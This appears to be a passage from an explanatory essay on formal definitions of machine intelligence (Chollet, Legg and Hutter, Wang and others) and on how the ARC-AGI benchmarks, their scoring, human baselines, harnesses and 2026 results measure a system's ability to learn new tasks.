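| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $I$ | The system's intelligence over the chosen scope |
| $T$ | One task; "Avg" averages over all the tasks in the scope |
| $\omega_T$ | How much the task matters to whoever is measuring |
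| $\theta_T$ | The level of skill that counts as good enough |
| $C$ | A curriculum, meaning one course of practice that gets the system to that level |
| $p_C$ | The probability of that curriculum |
| $GD_{T,C}$ | Generalization difficulty |
| $P_T$ | Priors |
| $E_{T,C}$ | Experience |

The three quantities in the fraction are

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid S_C)}{H(S)} \qquad P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid L_0)}{H(S)} \qquad E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \left[ H(S \mid L_t) - H(S \mid L_t, d_t) \right]$$

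Here *S* is the shortest program that does the task well enough, and $S_C$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice material. $L_0$ is the learner before practice, $L_t$ is the learner at step *t*, and $d_t$ is the data it receives at that step. Generalization difficulty is therefore the share of the solution that the practice material leaves unexplained. Chollet at one point describes it as the share that the practice material does explain, but this is a slip, because the easiest tests would then count as the hardest.

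The formula for experience counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner. A repeated lesson counts again only if the learner failed to absorb it before, so slow learning adds to the experience counted and lowers the score.

### Two learners with the same skill

Suppose two systems learn to sort parcels with 90% accuracy, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. The shortest program that sorts this accurately is 100 bits long. Both systems can get 80 of those bits from their practice examples and have the other 20 built in, so generalization difficulty and priors are both 0.2.

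Each example offers 8 bits that the learner doesn't yet have. The fast learner keeps all of them and has the 80 bits it needs after 10 examples, so its experience is 80/100, or 0.8. The slow learner keeps about a thousandth of what each example offers, so almost everything in the next example is still new to it. It needs 10,000 examples to collect the same 80 bits. By then the examples have offered it 80,000 bits, so its experience is 80,000/100, or 800. For simplicity, the task has a weight of 1 and each learner has only one possible curriculum.

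| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Solution built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples received | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Skill reached | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 800 | 0 |
| Score | 0.18 | about 0.0002 | 0.18 |

The fast learner's score is 0.9 × 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.18, which is 800 times the slow learner's. Both would get equal marks on a test of skill. In practice the gap between their scores would probably be wider, because 10,000 examples usually cover more of the test situations than 10 do, which lowers the generalization difficulty.

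The last column shows a weakness in the formula. A program whose author typed in the entire solution gets the same score as the fast learner, even though it learns nothing from the examples, because the formula treats built-in and learned bits alike. The formula alone therefore doesn't stop developers from supplying the skill themselves, but the choice of tasks does. ARC Prize asks for problems that the system has not seen and its developers did not anticipate, so the developers can't type in the solutions beforehand.

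Nobody can calculate the score in Chollet's formula exactly, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that does a given task. The formula is mainly useful as a guide to what a good test should control for, and Chollet published the first ARC benchmark in the same paper as an attempt at such a test.

Intelligence may also involve more than efficiency. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that such a "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. That seems right to me as an account of how people ordinarily use the word, since they also call someone intelligent for what they already understand.

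### Performance in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter's own measure is a weighted sum of performance, with no separate term for experience. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, they describe an agent that takes actions and an environment that responds with observations and rewards. An environment can be a game, a puzzle or anything else that a computer could simulate. The formula is

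$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

$\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$, and *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

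Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. Deep Blue scores very low under these weights because chess takes a long program to describe, which gives it a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the simpler environments. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

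Speed of learning affects the score because an agent can't recover the rewards it misses while learning. Legg and Hutter say that a fast learner is in this sense "data efficient". But the effect can be small. Suppose the parcel-sorting task runs for 100,000 rounds, the total reward is split equally among them, and a learner gets rewards only after it has mastered the task. The fast learner would collect 99.99% of the reward and the slow one 90%. Chollet's formula separates them by a factor of 800, and Legg and Hutter's by a factor of 1.1. But if all the rewards came in the first 1,000 rounds, the slow learner would get nothing.

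Under Legg and Hutter's definition, nothing that happened before the first round affects how intelligent an agent is judged to be. The agent can be any function from past events to actions, so its makers could have spent decades training it or typed in everything they knew. The definition also sets no limit on computing power, and Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would think it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

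This measure also depends on shortest programs, so it too can only be approximated. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward". A program's length depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which agent ranks higher. Legg and Hutter expected such changes to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the language was simple, but they had no complete solution.

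### Adapting with limited resources

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, builds his definition around limits that Legg and Hutter leave out. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system in this position has finite speed and memory, and it can face a new task on any subject at any moment, with limited time for each. It never has a guaranteed method, so it has to use its past experience as best it can.

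On this view, a fixed ability is the opposite of intelligence, so a sorting program is not intelligent even if it always works. Wang also counts an adjustment as adaptive if it was sensible given past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in the same journal, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because people judge animals and human experts that way. This would also make the definition easier to test, since an observer can more easily see whether a system succeeded than whether its attempt was reasonable.

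Xu, also at Temple, relaxes Wang's condition from insufficient resources to limited ones, so that ordinary machine learning counts as a kind of intelligence. General intelligence then requires adapting to an open environment, where problems have no set boundaries and old regularities may stop holding. Xu concludes that most AI systems show intelligence during training but none when tested afterwards, because they have stopped learning.

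In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) sets the standard for AGI as an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to plan useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against acting on it. Bennett calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some others. The comparison includes how much data and energy a system needs.

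Bennett objects that Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's both treat intelligence as a property of software alone. A program's success also depends on the hardware that runs it and on its surroundings, including the people who decide what counts as success. The effect of the harness on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is a mild example. Measuring the whole system partly addresses this problem but makes it harder to tell how much of a result is due to the model.

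Bennett also argued that models built by scaling up, such as GPT-4, struggle with novelty "and always will", because novelty means having few examples. The word "always" looks too strong after that model's results on ARC-AGI-3.

### How few is few

None of these definitions names a number of examples. Two well-known experiments show why a number alone would not mean much.

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, 2015) tested one-shot learning, which is learning from a single example. The test used handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, many of them unfamiliar to most people. A person or program saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 from that alphabet. People were wrong 4.5% of the time. The researchers' program, which represented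 each character as a sequence of pen strokes, was wrong 3.3% of the time, and a standard neural network trained on the same material was wrong 13.5% of the time.

The program saw one example of each new character, but it had already been trained on about 19,000 drawings from 30 other alphabets, with recordings of how people drew them. Its designers had also built in the idea that characters consist of strokes. The people had been reading and writing since childhood, so in both cases "one-shot" described only the last step of learning.

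Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI brought few-shot learning to language models in 2020 with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They used in-context learning, giving the model as many solved examples of a task as would fit in its input, usually 10 to 100. On one task, the model had to recover a word with stray punctuation and spaces inserted between its letters. GPT-3 succeeded about 8% of the time with instructions alone, 45% with one example and 67% with many.

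Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 probably learned such artificial tasks on the spot, because the tasks were unlikely to appear in its training data. For other tasks, they could not tell whether the model was learning something new or recognizing something from training. Better performance with added examples is therefore only weak evidence of learning unless the task is new to the model.

### Whether training on the internet counts

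GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. GPT-3 had therefore trained on more than two thousand times as many words before anyone showed it the few examples it was meant to learn from.

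This is the basis of Joscha Bach's objection that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on the entire internet. Bach also complained to Musser about the computing power that models use for even the simplest query. These complaints need different measures, one of data and one of computation. Chollet's basic formula covers information but not computation, Bennett's covers data and energy, and Legg and Hutter's leaves out both what happened before the test and how much computing the agent does.

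The usual reply is that people don't start from nothing either. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and a 20-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours. If we count a model's training against it, we should treat a person's history the same way.

Chollet accepts the part about evolution and treats what evolution has built into people as priors. But his formula counts the information a learner starts with, not the history that produced it. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution may have gone through far more trials than any training run, but each baby inherits very little of the result. Wang gives another reason to keep evolution apart from learning, which is that evolutionary changes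 arise independently of an individual's experience and selection acts on them later. Training adjusts a model's parameters in response to the data, so it is more like learning than evolution.

The comparison with childhood is stronger, especially for tasks that involve seeing and moving. A person who learns a new ball game in ten minutes draws on years of throwing and catching. But for text-based tasks, the model has had far more relevant practice than any person.

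Chollet's formula measures priors and experience relative to a particular task, so training data counts against a model only if it is relevant to that task. Training on the whole internet counts heavily against a model on a puzzle with thousands of close copies online, but not on a puzzle that the internet doesn't help with. In-context learning can therefore qualify as efficient learning even in a model with enormous training data, if the task is new enough. Checking this requires knowing what was in the training data, which companies seldom publish in full, so test designers have to use newly invented, held-out tasks.

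### Whether the learning has to last

Chollet's formula depends on whether a system reaches a level of skill, not on whether it keeps that skill. A model that learns a task from its input and loses it when the session ends could score well. Wang's definition is stricter because it describes a system that experience keeps changing for as long as it operates. The memory tests in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme also require a system to retain what it learns.

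Continual learning is learning that accumulates over time. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests it with sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, the system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure labels and inconsistent formats, such as some prices in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and gets a higher reward for using fewer, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the tables' names and formats change, which makes some of what the system has learned wrong.

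A strong model might do well on such questions without learning anything. To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The gain is the improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

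A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have a gain of 25%. The best system in the study gained 25.4%. It was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest possible method, keeping the full record of earlier problems in the model's input. The same model with a notepad for its own notes gained 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, cost the most to run and gained 8.6%. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and stick to it despite feedback. The models tested, which also included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the figures don't establish what the newest systems can do.

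Memory can also make a system succeed more often without making it reliable. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested Mistral Large, a language model with fixed parameters, on 97 tasks, with four attempts at each. Its success rate was 6.4% with no memory, 10.3% with a store of experience and 17.0% with a store of instruction. The number of tasks it solved at least once rose from 13 to 32, but the number it solved on all four attempts stayed at three (3.1%) in every condition.

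Mistral Large's success rate rose to 28.9% when it used a store of notes that Anthropic's Sonnet model had built. Much of its difficulty therefore seems to come from writing useful notes rather than using them. The result also shows that one model can pass on what it has learned to another as text, so it is harder to say whose learning this is.

Changing the parameters is the main alternative to keeping notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared the two approaches, along with methods that compress the model's input. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely, was best at learning updated facts but sensitive to unreliable rewards. Compressing the input saved resources but did little to improve models' ability to learn new tasks. The paper concludes that continual learning "is not a single capability". If so, a definition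 that requires lasting learning should specify whether it means keeping up with changing facts, acquiring new skills or remembering earlier work, because a system may do one and not another.

### Replacing AGI with speed of adaptation

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026) proposes replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, is a co-author. An SAI could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. The paper proposes measuring progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

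Goldfeder and colleagues start from the claim that human intelligence is specialized. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with ordinary computer programs, and seems good only because other people are worse. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to an earlier version of this argument by saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without those limits.

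They then judge existing definitions by whether the goal is feasible, whether the definition is consistent and whether anyone can assess progress towards it. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, since no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats all others when averaged equally over all possible problems. But Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight, so one agent can outperform another overall. A system can also improve its score without ever reaching the maximum.

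Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's definition as inconsistent because he concedes that human cognition is "general" only in a limited sense, which they call a contradiction in terms. In the original passage, Chollet discusses the human body, which can learn to swim or play the piano but is unfit for almost everywhere in the universe. He then extends the comparison to the mind, which evolved for particular problems and turned out to be useful for many others.

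Chollet uses "general" to mean covering a broad but limited scope, so there is no contradiction in this. His formula makes the limit explicit because it gives a score only for a stated set of tasks. At most, the complaint shows that "general" is a misleading word for what he measures. Goldfeder and colleagues come close to saying so, since they describe their definition as most similar to his and object mainly to the word and to using people as the benchmark.

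SAI does less well on their third criterion, that a definition must be assessable. It covers tasks outside the human range only if they have utility, but the paper doesn't define utility. Until someone decides which tasks are useful, nobody can measure how quickly a system adapts to them. Someone has to choose the scope in Chollet's definition too, but his formula at least requires the person measuring to state it.

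Speed also differs from efficiency. A program that plays millions of simulated games overnight may master a new board game sooner than a person who takes a month of lessons, but it uses far more experience. Goldfeder and colleagues cite this kind of self-play as a promising route to superhuman skill, though the program would score very low under Chollet's formula.

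## Testing the ability to learn new tasks: the ARC-AGI benchmarks

ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark Chollet published with his formula in 2019, limits what a solver can know beforehand and how much practice it gets, and changes the task every time. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. All leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. Eight months later, one scored 100%, but only with one of the two harnesses that ARC Prize uses.

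### A grid puzzle

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle is a few pairs of coloured grids followed by one grid whose partner is missing. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, according to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). People see the colours, while a language model usually gets each grid as rows of digits. In a made-up puzzle of this kind, one example pair might be:

```
Input              Output
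3 3 3 0 3 0 3      3 3 3 0 3 0 3
3 0 3 0 3 0 3      3 4 3 0 3 0 3
3 3 3 0 3 3 3      3 3 3 0 3 3 3
```

With 0 as black, 3 as green and 4 as yellow, the cell inside the green ring turns yellow and nothing else changes. One rule that fits is that yellow fills any space green completely encloses. A solver can reject the rule that any black cell with green on both sides turns yellow, because the cell inside the open-topped cup on the right also has green on both sides and stays black. A second pair with larger, crooked rings would show that the rule isn't limited to single cells. The solver then receives a new input and has two attempts to produce the entire output grid. It gets credit only if every cell is right.

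The puzzles depend on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that a shape can have an inside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so solving one helps little with the next. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but requires more steps of reasoning, such as applying several rules in order or working out what a symbol stands for. People spend about 30 seconds on average on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 on one from ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize tested the newer puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to check that all were solvable. The average human score is 60%, although *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that it isn't clear which set of puzzles this figure covers.

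*Navigating ARC-AGI* reports that ARC-AGI-2 has about 1,000 public training puzzles, 120 public evaluation puzzles and two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of a leak because the puzzles are sent to the companies' servers. It keeps the "fully private" set for its annual competition, where entries run without internet access.

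For years, making language models bigger hardly improved their scores on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted by Willison (2024). Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 stayed difficult for less time. In December 2025 ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with 37.6%. By 9 July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%, and by November GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6.2 also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so neither grid benchmark now distinguishes much between the best models.

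### An interactive game

A grid puzzle supplies all the evidence at the start, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the solver has to find it by playing a game that comes with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one of the public games, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player isn't told this.

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a list of available actions, which vary by game and may include five keys, an undo action and clicking on a cell. The player takes one action per turn, and nothing moves between turns. At launch, the standard prompt told models only that they were playing a game, that the goal was to win, and how to submit a move.

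The player first has to discover which patch of colour it controls, and can do so by pressing keys and watching what changes. It also has to work out the goal, because no text states it. The first level of every game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new complications. In the game tu93, the player has to learn how fights with guards work and predict where the patrols will be. A player who loses restarts the level. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that resetting also counts as an action and can't return the player to an earlier level.

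GPT-6 Astra played the game tu93 in a special harness that let it write and run code, so its programs give some idea of how it learned. It started with a program for finding its way through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened on screen. Nine of the 13 people who tried the game finished all nine levels.

ARC Prize built the games in its own studio and banned letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". The designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test applies the idea behind Chollet's formula, that the length of a program measures how much there is to learn. The designers also wanted random play to beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency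 for the tutorials.

There are 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics. ARC Prize never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

### The action-efficiency formula

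A system's score depends on how many levels it finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. If $h_l$ is the human baseline for level *l* and $a_l$ is the number of actions the system took, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

A system that needs 20 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 scores 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares the ratio of human to system actions, then caps the result at 115%. The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but the report's text also gives the maximum as 115%.

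Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels, of which the system finishes the first *k*, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The overall score is the average over all games.

In a nine-level game such as tu93, the weights add up to 45. A system that finishes every level but always takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. One that matches the baseline for six levels and then gets stuck scores higher, at 21/45, or about 47%. Commenters in lairv's Hacker News thread *ARC-AGI-3* complained on launch day that they couldn't tell from the score how many levels a model had completed. ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to system actions to penalize systems that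 try everything until something works. Without squaring, a system that took twice as many actions as people would score 50%.

Because testing is expensive, ARC Prize also stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, since finishing a level at that pace earns only 4% of the credit for that level. But levels come in a fixed order, so a system stopped on level 3 cannot attempt the later levels, which count for most of the score.

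Only actions in the game count towards the score. The time a model spends computing between moves does not affect it. The formula therefore measures how much experience of the game a system needs, which is close to what Chollet means by efficiency, but not how much computation it needs.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the launch results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two percentages measure different things. The AI figure is an efficiency score, while the human figure means that at least two people finished each game.

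The technical report counts 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458, and the foundation now says "approximately 500". The participants were members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. Each could attempt a given game only once, and an attempt typically lasted about seven minutes.

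On the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

The baseline in the formula is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. Because it leaves out everyone who didn't finish, the reference group is more capable than "the median human" suggests. When an even number of people finish, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. Only two people finished the last level of bp35, so its baseline is the higher of their counts. At launch, the baseline was more demanding: it was the second-best player's action count. ARC Prize changed this in April because one lucky choice by a player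 could distort a level's baseline. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, and the two changes together added about half a percentage point to scores.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 barely moved at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% in the spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Around the start of June, ARC Prize reported a record of 1.5% in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. In September, ARC Prize began to report results from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, so the earlier figures in this table are for the standard one. All the figures are for the semi-private games.

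| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| About 1 June | Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

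The standard-harness figures for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. They show that the benchmark is saturated with one harness but not the other.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games with less trial and error than people did. In the Provider Adapter, at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. It had expected a gap in action efficiency between people and AI to remain even after models learned to finish the games.

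### What the two harnesses do

OpenAI became suspicious of the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at the games although it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*. Its researchers found two causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

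The new version changed both settings by keeping the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and using compaction, which summarizes a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that this test is fairer because it trains its models with their reasoning retained and uses the same settings in its own products. OpenAI also sells the service that provides these settings, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

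The Provider Adapter works similarly. It preserves a model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction for long games, while the standard harness carries forward only the model's visible notes. ARC Prize now reports both because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under identical, minimal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

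GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings show how much this matters:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model did worse with a little private reasoning than with none. This may be because, without private reasoning, it reasons in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize also found the adapter cheaper at every setting. Runs cost $17,332 to $23,457 with the adapter and $26,098 to $49,791 with the standard harness.

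TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with reasoning switched off beat the standard harness with maximum reasoning by 34 points. It also criticizes the widely repeated comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. That criticism is right, but the headline goes too far, because most of the improvement came from the model in either setup. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. With reasoning retained, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden games, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public ones.

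The adapter is probably better for comparing models with people. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember from one move to the next what they were trying to do. The standard harness gives a model a notepad but not that memory. The standard harness is still useful for testing whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down, which matters in long projects.

Neither harness contains advice about the games, and ARC Prize has good reason to exclude it. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games and then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%. The same model scored 0% on the game bp35 with or without the harness, so the harness's designers evidently supplied much of the skill on tr87.

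ARC Prize also took the tr87 result as a sign that models could read the grids well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning for scores on this benchmark. If that is right, some of the early scores were low because models had trouble seeing shapes in thousands of digits, not because they learned slowly. The near-perfect scores since September make this less of a concern for the newest models, but it still matters to anyone who treats the early scores as a measure of learning alone.

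### The cost per game

The GPT-6 Astra run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The model cost about 27 times as much per attempt. Because people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games, ARC Prize paid them about $35 per finished game, roughly a tenth of the model's cost.

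ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost about 0.07 cents. But the price of a model covers chips, staff, power and profit, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The difference in cost may also be temporary. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% of puzzles at $1.90 each, while people were paid $5 per puzzle plus a fee for attending.

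### The 2026 competition

Entrants in the annual ARC Prize competition can't use commercial models, because their systems have to run offline on limited hardware. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the target on ARC-AGI-2 was 85% of the fully private set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in 2025 scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle.

Four teams passed 85% in the 2026 results, released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, which EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but nobody won that track's $700,000 grand prize. Faisal counts 8,466 teams across the two tracks.

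*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one top-ranked system learns. Its agents are built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card for the games. An agent guesses a game's rules and tests the guess with a short run of actions. It then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which it can consult after the earlier part of the game no longer fits in its input. The model's parameters do not change during the test games, so this is in-context learning, aided by these files. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3.

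The system learned each game on the spot, but its designer had prepared it thoroughly for this kind of game. Some versions used reinforcement learning on records of earlier play, and Frieder attributes the results to the combination of many such choices. This preparation is fair in a competition, where everyone builds for the same test. But a score of 75% from this system would support different conclusions about general ability than the same score from a model that nobody had prepared for the games.

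### Practice without the answers

Keeping the test puzzles hidden doesn't stop a developer from training on thousands of similar ones. A model can generate ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions, and train on the reasoning that worked. According to the technical report, this could produce millions of examples, enough that a model would hardly need to learn anything new during the test. In terms of Chollet's formula, this training would have removed most of the generalization difficulty.

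ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or any colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC puzzles use for those digits. The digits give no hint of these colours, so the model's training data must have included the format. This doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles or solved them by recall.

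Other results also suggest that preparation can raise scores on the grid puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, present a program with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles and costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that when the company Poetiq combined commercial models with its own ARC solver, one observer objected that the method might not transfer to real work. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialized but the system behind it was designed for general use. Each of these systems does well for its size or cost, but none of the scores shows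 that the system could learn anything outside the grids.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for because it has only 25 public games and the hidden ones use different mechanics. But a developer could still learn the format from the public games and build many more like them. ARC Prize can keep game-specific advice out of the harness, but it cannot control what a model was trained on. The rapid rise in scores after the public release could therefore reflect better general learning, practice at this kind of game, or both.

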